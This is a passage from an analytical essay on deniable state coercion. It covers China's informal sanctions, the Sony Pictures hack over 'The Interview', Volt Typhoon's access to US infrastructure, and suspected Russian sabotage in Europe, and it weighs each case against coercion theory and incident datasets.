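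Reynolds and Goodman assessed how well China did in eight cases.

| Target | Dispute | Chinese explanation | Immediate result for China | Strategic result for China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan, 2010 | Arrest of a fishing captain | No embargo existed | Mixed | Loss |
| Norway, 2010 | Nobel Peace Prize for a dissident | Health checks on salmon | Mixed | Mixed |
| Philippines, 2012 | Scarborough Shoal | Insects in fruit | Win | Mixed |
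| South Korea, 2016 | THAAD | Fire safety, public anger | Mixed | Loss |
| Mongolia, 2016 | Visit by the Dalai Lama | No link to the visit | Mixed win | Mixed win |
| Australia, 2017 and 2020 | Foreign-interference law, Covid-19 inquiry | Various technical objections | Loss | Loss |
| Canada, 2018 | Arrest of a Huawei executive | Pests in canola | Mixed | Loss |
| Lithuania, 2021 | Taiwanese office | No sanctions existed | Loss | Loss |

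China did best against Mongolia, which was in a recession, and the Philippines, where it also sent armed ships. But Reynolds and Goodman chose varied cases rather than a random sample, so the table does not give a reliable success rate. It also leaves out governments that gave in before China did anything. Nineteen countries, for example, stayed away from the 2010 Nobel ceremony after China asked foreign representatives not to attend. They may have feared similar treatment, though some probably sympathized with China.

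Reynolds and Goodman attribute China's weak record with sanctions partly to poor signaling, because a government that denies its sanctions cannot say exactly what would end them. They also acknowledge that vagueness may make other countries more cautious and give China more room to bargain. In South Korea's case, the sanctions' low cost seems to explain their weak results better than poor signaling does. Research suggests that sanctions start to have an effect when they cost the target about 2 percent of national income, roughly five times the Bank of Korea's estimate of the loss from the THAAD dispute.

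China has since relied more on sanctions it admits to. Between 2019 and 2021 it created a blacklist for foreign companies, an export-control law and a law against foreign sanctions, and in 2025 it announced new licensing rules for rare earth exports. Takshashila Institution's *China is Armed for an Age of Protracted Economic Warfare* (2026) argues that China now uses its economic tools not only to compel rivals but also to deny them capabilities, which does not require the target to make a concession.

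## The Sony Pictures hack and Chinese access to American infrastructure

In the THAAD dispute, China stated its demand but denied that it was punishing South Korea. North Korea took a similar approach to Sony Pictures in 2014, when hackers using an invented name demanded that the studio withdraw a film. American officials have found Volt Typhoon, a hacking group they attribute to the Chinese government, inside water, energy and transport networks, but China has never publicly said what it wants in return for leaving those networks alone.

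### The campaign against *The Interview*

*The Interview* is a comedy about a plot to assassinate North Korea's leader, Kim Jong Un. In June 2014, North Korea threatened merciless retaliation if the film came out, and over the summer Sony Pictures toned parts of it down. On November 24, Sony employees found their computers disabled, with a message from a group calling itself the Guardians of Peace. Over the following weeks the group published executives' emails, salary records and unreleased films.

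The hackers were slow to explain what they wanted. An email to executives shortly before the attack had asked for money without mentioning the film. On December 8 the group told Sony to stop the release, and on December 16 it threatened theaters that planned to show the film, reminding audiences of September 11, 2001. The largest chains pulled out, and the next day Sony cancelled the Christmas release. UC San Diego's *This Comedy Writes its Own Sequel as Tragedy* (2014), a blog post about the cancellation, called it the first major case in which a cyber operation had changed an actor's behavior so publicly.

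That verdict was premature. The hackers told Sony that its data would be safe if it caused no more trouble, but they also told it to take down the trailers and never release the film in any form. Sony met one demand and immediately received a larger one, which is what a coercer's assurance is supposed to prevent.

On December 19 the FBI blamed North Korea. President Obama criticized Sony for giving in and promised to retaliate for what he called "cyber vandalism," as GPPi's *The Sony Hack and the Law of War* (2015) recounts. The phrase put the attack well below an act of war, although *The 2014 Sony Hack* (2017), a law journal article, describes it as arguably an orchestrated attack on the United States. According to an analysis from the East-West Center, a research institute in Hawaii, no American president had previously blamed a state for a cyberattack, and the evidence remained publicly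 disputed.

Sony reversed its decision on December 23. It released the film online the next day and in about 330 theaters, most of them independent, on Christmas. Nobody attacked the theaters. The United States imposed sanctions in January 2015 and indicted a North Korean, Park Jin Hyok, in September 2018, according to Cyber Escalation Atlas' *Sony Pictures Entertainment Hack*. North Korea denied responsibility.

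### What North Korea achieved

Sharp (2017), in *On Cyber Coercion*, argues that the Sony hack worked better than most people think. He says cyber operations coerce by imposing costs, such as repairs, lost business and a damaged reputation, and by destabilizing the target's leadership. They do the latter by exposing embarrassing secrets and setting powerful people against each other. In his account, the target gives in once resisting hurts more than complying. Sharp puts the damage to Sony at $80 million and notes that a top executive stepped down. North Korea disrupted the film's release and in return faced sanctions that he describes as mostly symbolic.

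The executive, Amy Pascal, did not step down until February 2015, so her departure cannot explain the retreat in December, though the leaked emails may already have weakened her. The theaters' withdrawal is even harder to reconcile with this account. Sony cancelled the release after the chains backed out, and the chains had lost no data. They were responding to a threat of violence against their customers. The hack probably made that threat more believable, but three weeks of leaks alone had not stopped the release.

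Sharp also says that fewer people saw the film because of the attack, which is plausible but far from certain. About two million people watched it online over the holiday weekend, and sold-out showings would have added about 1.2 million, for a total of at most about 3.2 million. A normal release on 2,000 screens would have offered roughly 7.2 million seats over the same four days. If half of them had been full, 3.6 million people would have seen the film in theaters, but if 40 percent had been full, only 2.9 million would have.

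Sharp accepts the skeptics' objection that a film studio is a much easier target than a government, but he thinks the case still shows how a strong actor could coerce a weaker one. He adds that the United States might one day be in North Korea's position rather than Sony's. Still, Sony could comply by shelving one comedy, while a government under similar pressure would usually have to give up something it valued much more, and it could respond with police, soldiers and diplomats.

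A second attack that month tested this. On December 15, a self-described "Anti-Nuclear Power Group" began releasing documents about South Korea's nuclear plants, including reactor blueprints. According to The Cipher Brief, it demanded that South Korea shut down three reactors by Christmas. It threatened to publish 100,000 pages and cause "secondary destruction," and made a vague request for $10 billion. The message had a clear demand and a deadline, and the hackers had shown they held real documents. South Korea kept the reactors running, and Christmas passed without any destruction. The government later blamed North Korea.

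The hackers used a false name in both cases, so that does not explain why Sony gave way and South Korea did not. A more likely explanation is that Sony had less to lose by conceding and did not have to decide alone. Once the theater chains had refused to show the film, a Christmas release would have been difficult even if Sony had wanted to defy the hackers.

North Korea could also expect a mild response. The East-West Center analysis links the attack to the stability-instability paradox, in which both sides' fear of a major war makes smaller provocations safer. North Korea had long relied on this when provoking South Korea, and in 2014 it did the same when it attacked a company on American soil.

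### Chinese access to American infrastructure

In mid-2021, Volt Typhoon began entering the networks of infrastructure organizations on the American mainland and on Guam, a US territory in the Pacific with important military bases. *Major Cyber Incident* (Bamber and Shelley, 2026) lists communications, utilities, transportation and government among the targets. Microsoft and the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, published their findings on May 24, 2023. Microsoft concluded with medium confidence that the group was preparing to disrupt communications between the United States and Asia in a future crisis.

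By early 2024 American and allied officials were saying more firmly that the group was positioning itself to disrupt or destroy critical services if tensions rose or war broke out. The US intelligence agencies' 2025 threat assessment, quoted by MeriTalk, likewise described a campaign to prepare access for attacks "during crisis or conflict." Officials had found the access but had to infer what China meant to do with it.

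China publicly denied the accusations. In October 2024, a Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman said that Volt Typhoon was an international ransomware group. She accused American intelligence agencies and security companies of framing China to win larger budgets and contracts. An earlier Chinese report had made a similar case by misrepresenting research from two American companies, according to DGAP, a German foreign policy institute. The institute sees this as part of a shift since 2021 from only denying accusations to making counteraccusations.

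*A Tale of Two Typhoons* (Lonergan and Poznansky 2025) interprets the intrusions mainly as preparation for war. It contrasts Volt Typhoon with Salt Typhoon, a Chinese operation that spied on American telephone networks and so was useful immediately. Volt Typhoon's access is valuable mostly because China could use it later to slow American forces on their way to defend Taiwan, or to disrupt civilian life in the hope that frightened Americans would press their government to stay out.

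Slowing the military would be brute force in Schelling's sense, because it would work whether or not Washington understood why its ports had stopped functioning. Pressuring civilians would be coercion, and Lonergan and Poznansky think it might backfire by uniting the public behind a strong response. Neither approach requires China to reveal anything beforehand.

*The Cyber Gap*, a report by Ferren, Segal and Doshi that the Council on Foreign Relations published in September 2026, gives peacetime more weight. It says that China built its hacking apparatus both to gain leverage in peacetime and to cause havoc in a conflict. China can have that leverage only if American leaders know that it could do serious damage and have some idea of what would provoke China to do it.

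### The Geneva meeting

American officials may have received such a message in December 2024, when a delegation from the outgoing Biden administration held a secret half-day meeting with Chinese officials in Geneva. The Wall Street Journal reported the following April that Wang Lei, a senior cyber official in China's Foreign Ministry, had indicated that the infrastructure hacks resulted from American military support for Taiwan. *China admitted its role in Volt Typhoon cyberattacks on U.S. infrastructure* (Paganini, 2025) quotes the Journal's account at length.

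Neither Wang nor his colleagues said directly that China was responsible. A former American official called the remarks "indirect and somewhat ambiguous," according to *China Sort of Admits to Being Behind Volt Typhoon* (Schneier, 2025). Most of the delegation nevertheless took them as a tacit admission and a warning about Taiwan. *In Secret Meeting, China Acknowledged Role in U.S. Infrastructure Hacks* (Benton Institute) reports that the remarks startled Americans who were used to hearing Chinese officials blame criminals or accuse the United States of inventing the story.

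Other outlets made the admission sound clearer as they repeated it. WLS-AM's *China admits conducting cyberattacks against US* (2025) attributed it to a "top Chinese leader," which overstates both Wang's rank and what he said. The same article quotes Dakota Cary, a China specialist at the security company SentinelOne, who thought a Chinese official would acknowledge the intrusions, even privately, only on instructions from the top of Xi Jinping's government. If so, the remarks were a deliberate signal. But Cary was reasoning from how the Chinese system usually works, and the argument assumes Wang meant to acknowledge the intrusions.

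China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs called the story complete disinformation in *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson’s Remarks on U.S. Media’s Distorted and False Report* (2025). The statement also said that China had complained to Washington about American cyberattacks on Chinese infrastructure and about U.S.-Taiwan military cyber cooperation. An official making those complaints in Geneva would have mentioned Taiwan and infrastructure hacking in the same meeting, and listeners who already blamed China could have taken this as a confession. But China also had good reason to deny a real signal once the press reported it, so the denial is weak evidence either way.

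Wang's position in the Foreign Ministry adds to the uncertainty. A participant in a Lawfare podcast said that China's military typically prepares attacks on infrastructure. Wang may have been relaying a message from the leadership or answering an awkward question about operations his ministry did not run.

Even if China meant its access as a warning, its demand would have been unclear. The American officials in Paganini's account thought China wanted to frighten the United States out of joining a future war over Taiwan. That would be deterrence, and Washington could comply by waiting. WLS-AM instead describes a warning against continuing to support Taiwan. That would be compellence, because Washington would have to change what it was already doing, for example by cancelling arms sales or training.

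The reported remarks also did not include an assurance. China could hardly offer to withdraw from networks that it denied having entered, and the United States would have had trouble verifying a withdrawal. The timing was also odd for a demand, since the Biden administration had only weeks left in office. The timing makes more sense if China expected the Americans to pass on a general warning to their successors.

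In October 2026, Black Lotus Labs, the research arm of the telecommunications company Lumen, reported that Volt Typhoon was still active and said it had notified hundreds of victims. Kapko (2026) reports in *Researchers uncover Volt Typhoon’s covert, ephemeral network* that the group had concealed itself with a constantly changing network since late 2023, and relied on it more heavily after American authorities disrupted another network in early 2024. Energy Department facilities and utilities were also affected, according to sources cited by DiMolfetta (2026) in *China’s ‘Volt Typhoon’ quietly built another hacking network following US crackdown*.

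Washington's public statements have been less consistent. The intelligence agencies' 2026 threat assessment does not mention Volt Typhoon by name, which BISI's *2026 US Annual Threat Assessment* criticizes as a significant omission. It still ranks China as the most active and persistent cyber threat to American infrastructure, according to WaterISAC's *The U.S. Intelligence Community's 2026 Annual Threat Assessment*. The omission is weak evidence of a concession, or of the tacit collusion Carson describes, since federal authorities publicly announced in August 2026 that they had disrupted a yearslong China-backed campaign against critical sectors and federal agencies (Jones, 2026, *Federal authorities disrupt China-backed hacking operation targeting US critical infrastructure*).

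### Claiming an attack in public or in private

The table compares what the two targets learned.

| | Sony, 2014 | Volt Typhoon, since 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| **Sender** | A false name; the FBI blamed North Korea within a month | China, according to American and allied agencies |
| **Demand** | Do not release the film | None in public; perhaps restraint over Taiwan, hinted at in private |
| **Harm so far** | Leaked data, disabled computers | Access, but no known disruption of services |
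| **Threat** | More leaks, violence at theaters | Left to the target to infer |
| **Assurance** | Data safe if Sony caused no more trouble | None reported |

Research on attribution usually examines whether the victim can identify the attacker. Poznansky and Perkoski (2016), in *Attribution and Secrecy in Cyberspace*, ask why some attackers identify themselves, a choice they later called voluntary attribution. They distinguish secrecy about the operation itself from secrecy about who was responsible. Attackers nearly always have to hide a cyber operation while preparing and carrying it out, because a victim who knew about it would block it. Whether to admit responsibility afterward is a political decision.

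This distinction shows why Volt Typhoon's concealment is consistent with both explanations, including the one in which China wanted Washington to know about the threat. A researcher at Black Lotus Labs told Kapko that the group spent considerable effort purely on making its operations hard to discover and trace. A coercer that wanted its target to know about the threat in general would still have to hide each foothold, or it would soon have no threat left.

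According to Poznansky and Perkoski, attackers are least likely to claim operations that work without the victim's cooperation, such as espionage or sabotage, because they gain nothing by admitting to them and may lose their access. They have more reason to claim an operation when they want the victim to comply, because showing that they have already done damage makes their threats more believable.

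An attacker can claim responsibility publicly or privately. A public claim does the most for its reputation because it impresses bystanders as well as the victim. A private claim, such as a recognizable signature or a quiet message, does less for the attacker's reputation but makes the victim more likely to comply, because the victim's government can pretend not to know who attacked it and concede without facing demands to retaliate. Poznansky and Perkoski draw on Carson's work on collusion for this point.

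If the American delegation understood Wang correctly, his remarks were a very cautious private claim. They also show how easily a leak can undermine such a claim. After the Wall Street Journal reported the story, China kept its deniability, but Washington lost much of its own. It could no longer pretend that it had heard nothing, and any later restraint over Taiwan could have looked like submission to Chinese hackers.

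The Sony hack fits a category that Poznansky and Perkoski call cyber blackmail. Blackmailers can prove they hold stolen material by releasing some of it, without identifying themselves. Sony knew that the Guardians of Peace had its emails and financial records, whoever they were. Cyber blackmail is therefore a partial exception to Borghard and Lonergan's claim that coercion requires attribution. The exception applies best when the threat is to publish something, so it explains the threat to Sony better than the threat to the theaters.

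Poznansky and Perkoski expect hacking groups without a state behind them to claim attacks more often than states do, because such groups have to prove their capability and are harder to punish. By inventing such a group, North Korea could make open threats in the group's name and leave Washington to work out how to retaliate. The deception failed once the FBI attributed the attack to North Korea, but Sony had already cancelled the release of *The Interview*.

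### Neither confirming nor denying

Governments accused of a cyber operation can also avoid either claiming or denying it. *#SorryNotSorry* (2021), by political scientists Joseph Brown and Tanisha Fazal, argues that accused states typically do this. Some refuse to comment, and others issue a "non-denial denial," which sounds like a denial but leaves open the possibility that they were involved.

Brown and Fazal think this ambiguity serves two aims that seem to conflict. A state that remains a suspect can encourage rivals to think it has impressive capabilities and the will to use them. Because it has admitted nothing, its rivals are under less pressure to escalate. Refusing to deny involvement can also improve the reputation of a state's allies. After the Stuxnet attack on Iran, for example, a government unsure whether the United States or Israel had the necessary skill might cautiously assume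 both did.

North Korea and the United States both made ambiguous public statements during the Sony affair. In early December 2014, North Korea denied carrying out the attack but said it might have been a righteous deed by its supporters. Later that month, days after Obama promised a response, North Korea lost its internet connection for several hours. American officials would not say whether they had caused the outage. A State Department spokeswoman said only that some American responses would be visible and others might not be.

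North Korea therefore had to consider that the United States might have cut off its internet connection and might do so again. But Washington would have gained the same benefit from an accident or an attack by amateur hackers, as long as it refused to comment. Lord Carrington's refusal to deny British arms shipments to Afghanistan had the same weakness. An ambiguous statement about a past attack also does little to explain what the target should do next.

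China's public statements on Volt Typhoon do not fit Brown and Fazal's pattern, because Beijing flatly denied the accusations and blamed someone else. The reported remarks in Geneva fit it much better. China may have denied responsibility in public while hinting at it ambiguously to the officials who might influence policy on Taiwan.

### Threats that the target can repair

A government can threaten an air strike by showing the target its bombers without making them useless, but if it threatens a cyberattack on a particular power company, the company may look for the weakness and repair it. Poznansky and Perkoski therefore think that threats of specific cyberattacks will rarely work, and that threatening unspecified future attacks works better. Such threats reveal less but are easier to dismiss as bluffs.

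A simple calculation shows the tradeoff. Let *b* be the probability the target assigns to the attack working if the coercer demonstrates nothing, and *b*′ the probability after a demonstration, before any repairs. Let *s* be the share of the threatened harm that the target can remove because of what it has learned. A demonstration strengthens the threat only if

*b*′ × (1 − *s*) > *b*.

Suppose a demonstration would raise the target's belief from 0.3 to 0.9. It would strengthen the threat only if the target could repair less than two thirds of the danger. If the target could repair nine tenths, the strength of the threat would fall from 0.3 to 0.09 (0.9 × 0.1).

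Blackmail largely avoids this problem. Sony could not undo the theft of its emails, so *s* was close to zero, and each release made the threat of further releases more believable. But each release also used up some of the material, and a victim has less to fear once its worst secrets are public.

Volt Typhoon may escape it for a different reason. If a group has hundreds of independent points of access, losing one barely weakens it. But if they all depend on the same weakness, a defender who discovers one could eliminate them all. The group's continued activity after the 2024 disruption suggests that American defenders have removed individual pieces but not its ability to replace them. That resilience would make a threat more credible, even though China has never demonstrated an attack.

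American officials told Congress and the public that China could cut telecommunications and pollute water supplies, and the incoming national security adviser, Mike Waltz, spoke of "cyber time bombs," as Lonergan and Poznansky recount. Officials had good reason to warn utilities, but the warnings also advertised Chinese capability without any effort by China. Washington would have the usual difficulty deterring these attacks by threatening to disrupt Chinese systems in return because, as Lonergan and Poznansky note, it would have to signal credibly to Beijing beforehand what it could do.

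A state's past attacks can partly substitute for a demonstration. Real Instituto Elcano's *Coercion and Cyberspace*, by Miguel Alberto Gomez, points out that this does not help newcomers, who have no past attacks to point to. Gomez adds that a demonstration can endanger spies as well as software. Stuxnet needed spies to deliver it, and its discovery would have alerted Iran to their presence.

He also identifies an assurance problem peculiar to cyber operations. States constantly spy on each other's networks with tools much like those they would use in an attack. A target that made a concession and then found an intruder could not easily tell whether the coercer had broken its promise or was only spying as usual. If China promised to leave American infrastructure alone, American investigators would face the same difficulty with the next intrusion they found.

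### How often cyber operations win concessions

Gomez reports that fewer than 5 percent of coercive cyber operations have achieved their aims. The studies he cites date from 2013 to 2016, so the figure predates Volt Typhoon and may not reflect the current success rate. The low figure fits his account, in which cyber coercers struggle to communicate their threats, choose harm that the target cares about, prove their resolve and reassure the target.

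The success rate of cyber coercion also depends heavily on what researchers count as an attempt. If they find 200 hostile cyber operations between rival states and 10 concessions, the success rate is 5 percent. If only 50 of those operations came with a demand that the target could have recognized, the rate among real attempts at coercion would be 20 percent. Researchers have to decide how to classify unclaimed operations like Volt Typhoon, which could go into either group.

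Judging whether the coercion succeeded is just as difficult. Sony cancelled the film and then released it, so a researcher could record the case as a success, a failure or something in between. Poznansky and Perkoski call it a partial success, which seems right. Sony's release plans changed permanently, but anyone who wanted to watch the film could do so by Christmas.

Private coercion may not appear in the figures. A government that gives in to a quiet threat has good reason to hide both the threat and its own retreat. Poznansky and Perkoski warn that outsiders may be unable to distinguish coercion from free choice. Omitting these cases would make the measured success rate too low if secret threats succeed more often than public ones. But governments can also keep quiet about secret threats they have ignored, so the missing cases could just as well be failures.

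## Russian sabotage in Europe since 2022

People working for Russia have done much more visible damage in Europe than Volt Typhoon, which has never disrupted a service as far as anyone outside China knows. Since the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, they have burned warehouses, blown up a stretch of railway and sent incendiary parcels through air-freight hubs, mostly in countries that arm Ukraine. Moscow denies all of it. In May 2026, President Putin challenged the Associated Press to "name one proven fact" (Moulson, 2026, *Germany blames Russia for last month's attempted drone attack at Leipzig airport*).

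### The counts and what goes into them

The International Institute for Strategic Studies (IISS), a London think tank, published the newest figures in November 2026. According to The Insider's *Russian acts of sabotage in Europe up 16% over the past year* (2026), Russia-linked sabotage rose 16 percent in the 12 months to September. Arson attacks rose from 7 to 14, and incidents with explosives from 4 to 11. But according to Meanwhile in Ukraine's *Russian Sabotage Rose 16% in Europe. Aid to Ukraine Still Flows* (2026), IISS recorded fewer Russian operations overall, a category that also includes reconnaissance and intimidation. Arson's published share of these operations rose from 7 to 16 percent, which implies that the total fell from about 100 to about 90. The campaign seems to have become more destructive but not larger.

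Other researchers use different rules for which incidents to count. *More of the Same. Russia's Crime-Terror Nexus* (2026), from ICCT, a counterterrorism institute in The Hague, covers only incidents that researchers can confidently attribute to the Kremlin. ACLED, which collects data on political violence, counts suspected Russian activity. Cole (2026), in *Russian sabotage & cyber attacks hit all time high*, reports figures from Dragonfly, a risk-intelligence firm that counts anything potentially linked to Russia.

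| Dataset | Period | Incidents | What makes an incident Russian |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICCT | February 2022 to February 2026 | 151 | Confident attribution to the Kremlin |
| Associated Press | February 2022 to September 2026 | About 200 | Western officials have blamed Russia |
| ACLED | January 2022 to April 2025 | 190 | Suspicion |
| Dragonfly | February 2022 to August 2026 | More than 800 | A potential link |
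| IISS | October 2025 to September 2026 | About 90 (implied) | A link to Russian intelligence activity |

A strict rule for counting incidents understates sabotage in recent years, because evidence arrives late. Of the 41 incidents ICCT added in its latest update, 20 dated from 2024. German authorities recorded 320 suspected sabotage attempts in 2025 but rarely identified the perpetrators. A loose rule counts incidents that are not sabotage, such as the stray military drones from the war in Ukraine that make up more than a third of Dragonfly's recent incidents.

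The datasets differ even on the trend. Dragonfly counted 59 incidents in 2023, 177 in 2024 and 194 in the first eight months of 2026, which it says was 62 percent more than a year earlier. That implies about 120 in the same months of 2025, roughly the 2024 pace. But Seth Jones of CSIS, who counts only sabotage and attempted sabotage, found a steep drop, to four cases in the first half of 2025, according to Small Wars Journal (2025).

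The ranking of countries also depends on the criteria for counting incidents. ACLED ranks Germany first with 39 incidents, followed by Norway and Finland, and its largest category is drone overflights. ICCT ranks Poland first with 31 and finds few cases in Scandinavia. It suggests that Russia may have subcontracted its Scandinavian operations to Iran. A simpler explanation is that drone sightings seldom lead to an arrest, so few meet a strict standard of attribution.

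Most of the attackers are not spies. Dragonfly estimates that Russian officers carried out 64 percent of incidents before 2022 and fewer than one in ten since 2024. By then, European governments had expelled about half of the Russian intelligence officers working under diplomatic cover. ICCT has identified 172 perpetrators, of whom about 95 percent had no formal tie to Russian intelligence. Nearly all of them wanted money. Eleven were under 18, and many of the young recruits did not know who was paying them. Such recruits are not told what Moscow wants, so they cannot reveal it to investigators.

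### Troitskiy's account of tacit coercion

*Tacit Coercion and Its Dilemmas* (Troitskiy, 2026) offers a theory of how attacks like these could still coerce. Troitskiy defines tacit coercion as covert, plausibly deniable attacks, short of war, that signal an adversary to adjust its behavior discreetly. It relies on ambiguity and the implied risk of something worse, whereas traditional deterrence relies on red lines and explicit threats. Since nobody has announced a demand, the target can give way without appearing to, which Troitskiy calls an off-ramp.

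For deniable sabotage to work as coercion, the target's intelligence services have to identify who was responsible and connect the attack to a dispute. Its leaders have to imagine a larger attack and care enough to prevent it. They then trim a policy and give some other reason for doing so. That explanation resembles the cover stories that Joseph and Malis describe, except that the target supplies it.

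Troitskiy also sees a dilemma for the West. Officials may recognize the pattern in private while playing down each incident in public, but relying too much on off-ramps risks normalizing such attacks and encouraging more of them.

In this account, the attack itself does not have to convey the demand or the assurance, but the target has to learn of them somehow. Russian leaders have hinted at them publicly. In late May 2024, weeks after press reports of Western warnings about sabotage, Putin said European members of NATO should remember that they were small, densely populated states, a remark quoted in The Moscow Times' *How to Understand Russia's Shadow War Against the West* (2024). In Meduza's *Hangman, hangman* (2026), Anton Barbashin, editorial director of the website Riddle, is confident that Moscow went further in private, assuring European leaders through Hungary's Viktor Orbán and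 others that the sabotage would stop if they stopped supplying weapons.

If he is right, Europe has received a nearly complete coercive message, split between deniable attacks and a private envoy, much as Washington split its message to Hanoi in 1964. But Meduza cites no document or witness for the claim, and no European leader has confirmed it.

### The incendiary parcels of 2024

In July 2024, parcels sent from Lithuania caught fire at freight depots in Leipzig and Birmingham and near Warsaw. The Leipzig parcel set a freight container alight before workers could load it onto a cargo plane. Western security officials suspected Russian intelligence, and Polish authorities have named the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service. The Washington Post reported that the fires may have been trial runs for flights to the United States and Canada, and Lithuania and Poland later charged at least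 20 people, according to The Moscow Times (2026). ICCT reports that one courier also carried hidden explosives, which Polish authorities say the GRU meant to use in drone attacks, some during matches of the 2024 European football championship.

The Biden administration first warned Russia in private. The New York Times reported in January 2025 that President Biden had sent his national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, and the CIA director, William Burns, to tell senior Russian officials that the United States would hold Russia responsible for "enabling terrorism" if the plot caused mass casualties. American officials did not know whether Putin had ordered the operation or had even heard of it, and the warnings were partly meant to make sure he knew about it.

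As a coercive message, the American warning was better than the parcels. Moscow knew who had sent it and which act to avoid, and could comply by doing nothing. The warning also let Putin stop the operation without admitting that it existed.

It is harder to say whether the warning worked. Diaz writes in *Gray Zone Attacks Against U.S. Allies and Partners*, the Council on Foreign Relations' 2026 playbook, that quiet warnings about red lines have "demonstrably deterred follow-on attacks in the past." He does not say which attacks, and "demonstrably" is too strong for the parcel case, because police had also arrested part of the network and carriers had tightened their screening. Jones's low count for early 2025 would fit a successful warning, but Small Wars Journal partly credits renewed Western countermeasures and cautions that deterrence is very difficult to measure. In October 2025, Romanian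 and Polish authorities foiled another parcel plot, this time against a Ukrainian courier company's building in Bucharest. I suspect the warning made Moscow more careful about aircraft but had little effect on anything else.

The parcels are evidence against Troitskiy's theory, at least for Washington. American officials saw a danger to aviation and responded to that. Nothing in the plot indicated which policy they should change, and in November 2024 Biden let Ukraine fire long-range American missiles into Russia, the opposite of what Moscow wanted.

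### Broken cables in the Baltic

Intent is harder to establish when a ship damages undersea infrastructure than it was with the parcels. In October 2023 a Chinese-flagged ship, the Newnew Polar Bear, cut the Balticconnector gas pipeline between Finland and Estonia by dragging its anchor across it. The ship reached Russian waters before the authorities could act, which Diaz blames on the lack of an agreed response. Diaz also counts damage to the Estlink 2 power cable and at least eleven telecommunications cables in the Baltic since 2022.

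The argument that damage to Baltic Sea cables was sabotage rests mostly on the pattern of incidents. Gabrielius Landsbergis, Lithuania's former foreign minister, told CBS News that such events were new and directly associated with Russian aggression. Kyiv Independent's *Russia's Baltic Sea sabotage is no accident, it's strategy* calls it naïve to blame poor seamanship for repeated damage in such an important sea. Several of the ships involved had come from Russian ports. On December 31, 2025, a cargo ship from St. Petersburg allegedly damaged another cable with its anchor. *Russia Targets NATO Frontline States* (Davis, 2026) describes this incident as attempted sabotage. Russia denies interfering with cables.

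The same opinion piece in the Kyiv Independent was arguing against a Washington Post report, according to which American and European intelligence officials thought recent cable damage had been accidental. The official investigations have not proved them wrong:

- Swedish investigators could not establish whether a Chinese ship, the Yi Peng 3, had cut two cables deliberately in November 2024.
- A Swedish prosecutor ruled out sabotage by another ship, the Vezhen, in January 2025, and pointed to bad weather, faulty equipment and poor seamanship.
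- Finland charged the captain and two officers of the Eagle S, a tanker that had damaged Estlink 2 and four other cables on Christmas Day 2024. In October 2025 the Helsinki District Court dismissed the case because the damage had occurred outside Finland's territorial waters.
- Finnish police detained the ship involved in the December 2025 incident but released it on January 12, according to *Russia's Arctic shadow war*, which says they kept hold of one crew member.

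The Eagle S ruling concerned jurisdiction, so it left the question of intent unresolved. If no court can hear such a case, that question may never be resolved, which benefits a saboteur.

Sabotage that can pass for an accident does not suit a coercer. Suppose, hypothetically, that accidents break two cables a year on average, and Russia breaks another two a year on average for as long as a country arms Ukraine. If the country gives in and Russia stops, the chance of at least one break in the following year is still 1 − *e*⁻², or about 86 percent, assuming accidents happen independently of each other. The government would probably conclude that Russia had cheated. If the country refused instead, and Russian attacks varied in the same random way, about 24 percent of years would bring two breaks or fewer, which is no more than the average after complying. Any target that cannot separate attacks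 from accidents will have trouble learning that its own policy affects how many attacks it suffers.

Uncertainty can also lead analysts to attribute an incident to the wrong party. Diaz lists the Nord Stream gas pipelines, which explosions wrecked in September 2022, among the damage from Russia's campaign, but German prosecutors suspect a group of Ukrainians.

Most government responses have not depended on knowing the motive. In January 2025 NATO began Baltic Sentry, an operation to monitor ships near undersea infrastructure. Diaz credits it with reducing cable incidents and says visible deterrence can work even without attribution. That may be so, but patrols would also make careless crews more careful, so a decline would not show whether the earlier breaks were deliberate.

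### What Russia may be trying to do

Researchers offer at least four explanations for the campaign as a whole. Troitskiy and Barbashin offer the first, that Russia wants to coerce European governments into cutting aid to Ukraine. The choice of countries fits this well. *Europe's Strategic Trap* (Iven, Mansfield et al., 2026), a study from the Hague Centre for Strategic Studies, notes that nobody has recorded an attack on European states that do not support Ukraine, such as Hungary, Serbia and Switzerland. In Bulgaria, warehouses belonging to the arms maker EMCO exploded days after the government announced it would join a coalition supplying artillery shells.

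The EMCO explosions are equally consistent with attrition, since destroyed ammunition cannot reach Ukraine whatever the Bulgarian government decides. Euractiv's *How money drives Russia's sabotage campaign in Europe* (2026) describes the purpose as raising the cost of European support. Carnegie Endowment (2026) expects Russia to rely more on such cheap methods when it is short of money. Dragonfly found that half of suspected sabotage incidents since June 2026 hit defense-industrial or military sites, compared with fewer than one in ten before. This suggests that Russia increasingly wants to damage the supply line. Guards and investigations also cost money, and Barbashin thinks that limited provocations divert resources from Kyiv to defense at home.

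RUSI's *Russian Sabotage of NATO Infrastructure* describes the attacks as probing NATO's red lines and vulnerabilities, which would be useful before a larger war. Small Wars Journal (2026) argues that Russia has begun preparing its shadow fleet, the tankers that carry its oil in breach of sanctions, to act as a paramilitary vanguard for its regular forces. IISS concluded in July 2026 that such ships had probably launched some of the drones that entered NATO airspace in 2025. This evidence shows what Russia can do more clearly than what it intends, because a state collects much the same information about ports and railways whether it means to invade, burn a warehouse or frighten a minister.

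Greene, introducing a 2026 study by the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), doubts that the campaign has such a definite purpose. He argues that Russia's security services earn budgets and standing by being active, so they count disruption as success whether or not it achieves anything, which biases the system toward escalation. IISS thinks the Kremlin probably sets priorities and leaves the services to manage operations. Some incidents do seem to have been carried out mainly to show activity. Eleven Serbians arrested in 2025, whom French authorities linked to Russia, had poured paint over Jewish sites and left pigs' heads outside mosques in the Paris area. Neither act has any obvious connection to arms for Ukraine.

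These readings are partly compatible, because a government could pursue attrition and still accept a concession if one came. Loose control is harder to reconcile with coercion. If the intelligence services benefit from continuing the sabotage, a promise from Moscow to stop is less credible, and Europeans would be right to discount anything they heard through Orbán.

### Whether Europe gave way

According to IISS, sabotage has not significantly reduced military aid to Ukraine or persuaded European governments to abandon Kyiv. European defense spending rose by about 12 percent in 2024 and again in 2025. An earlier IISS report, *The Scale of Russian Sabotage Operations Against Europe's Critical Infrastructure* (2025), also found that Russia had failed in its primary aim.

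Iven and colleagues disagree. They divide the campaign into six steps: Russia picks a European decision it wants to block, finds the weak point, signals its demand, attacks, gets the change it wanted and stops. The last step matters most as evidence, because Russia would have no reason to stop if its aim were attrition or preparation for war. They apply the sequence to two decisions in 2025.

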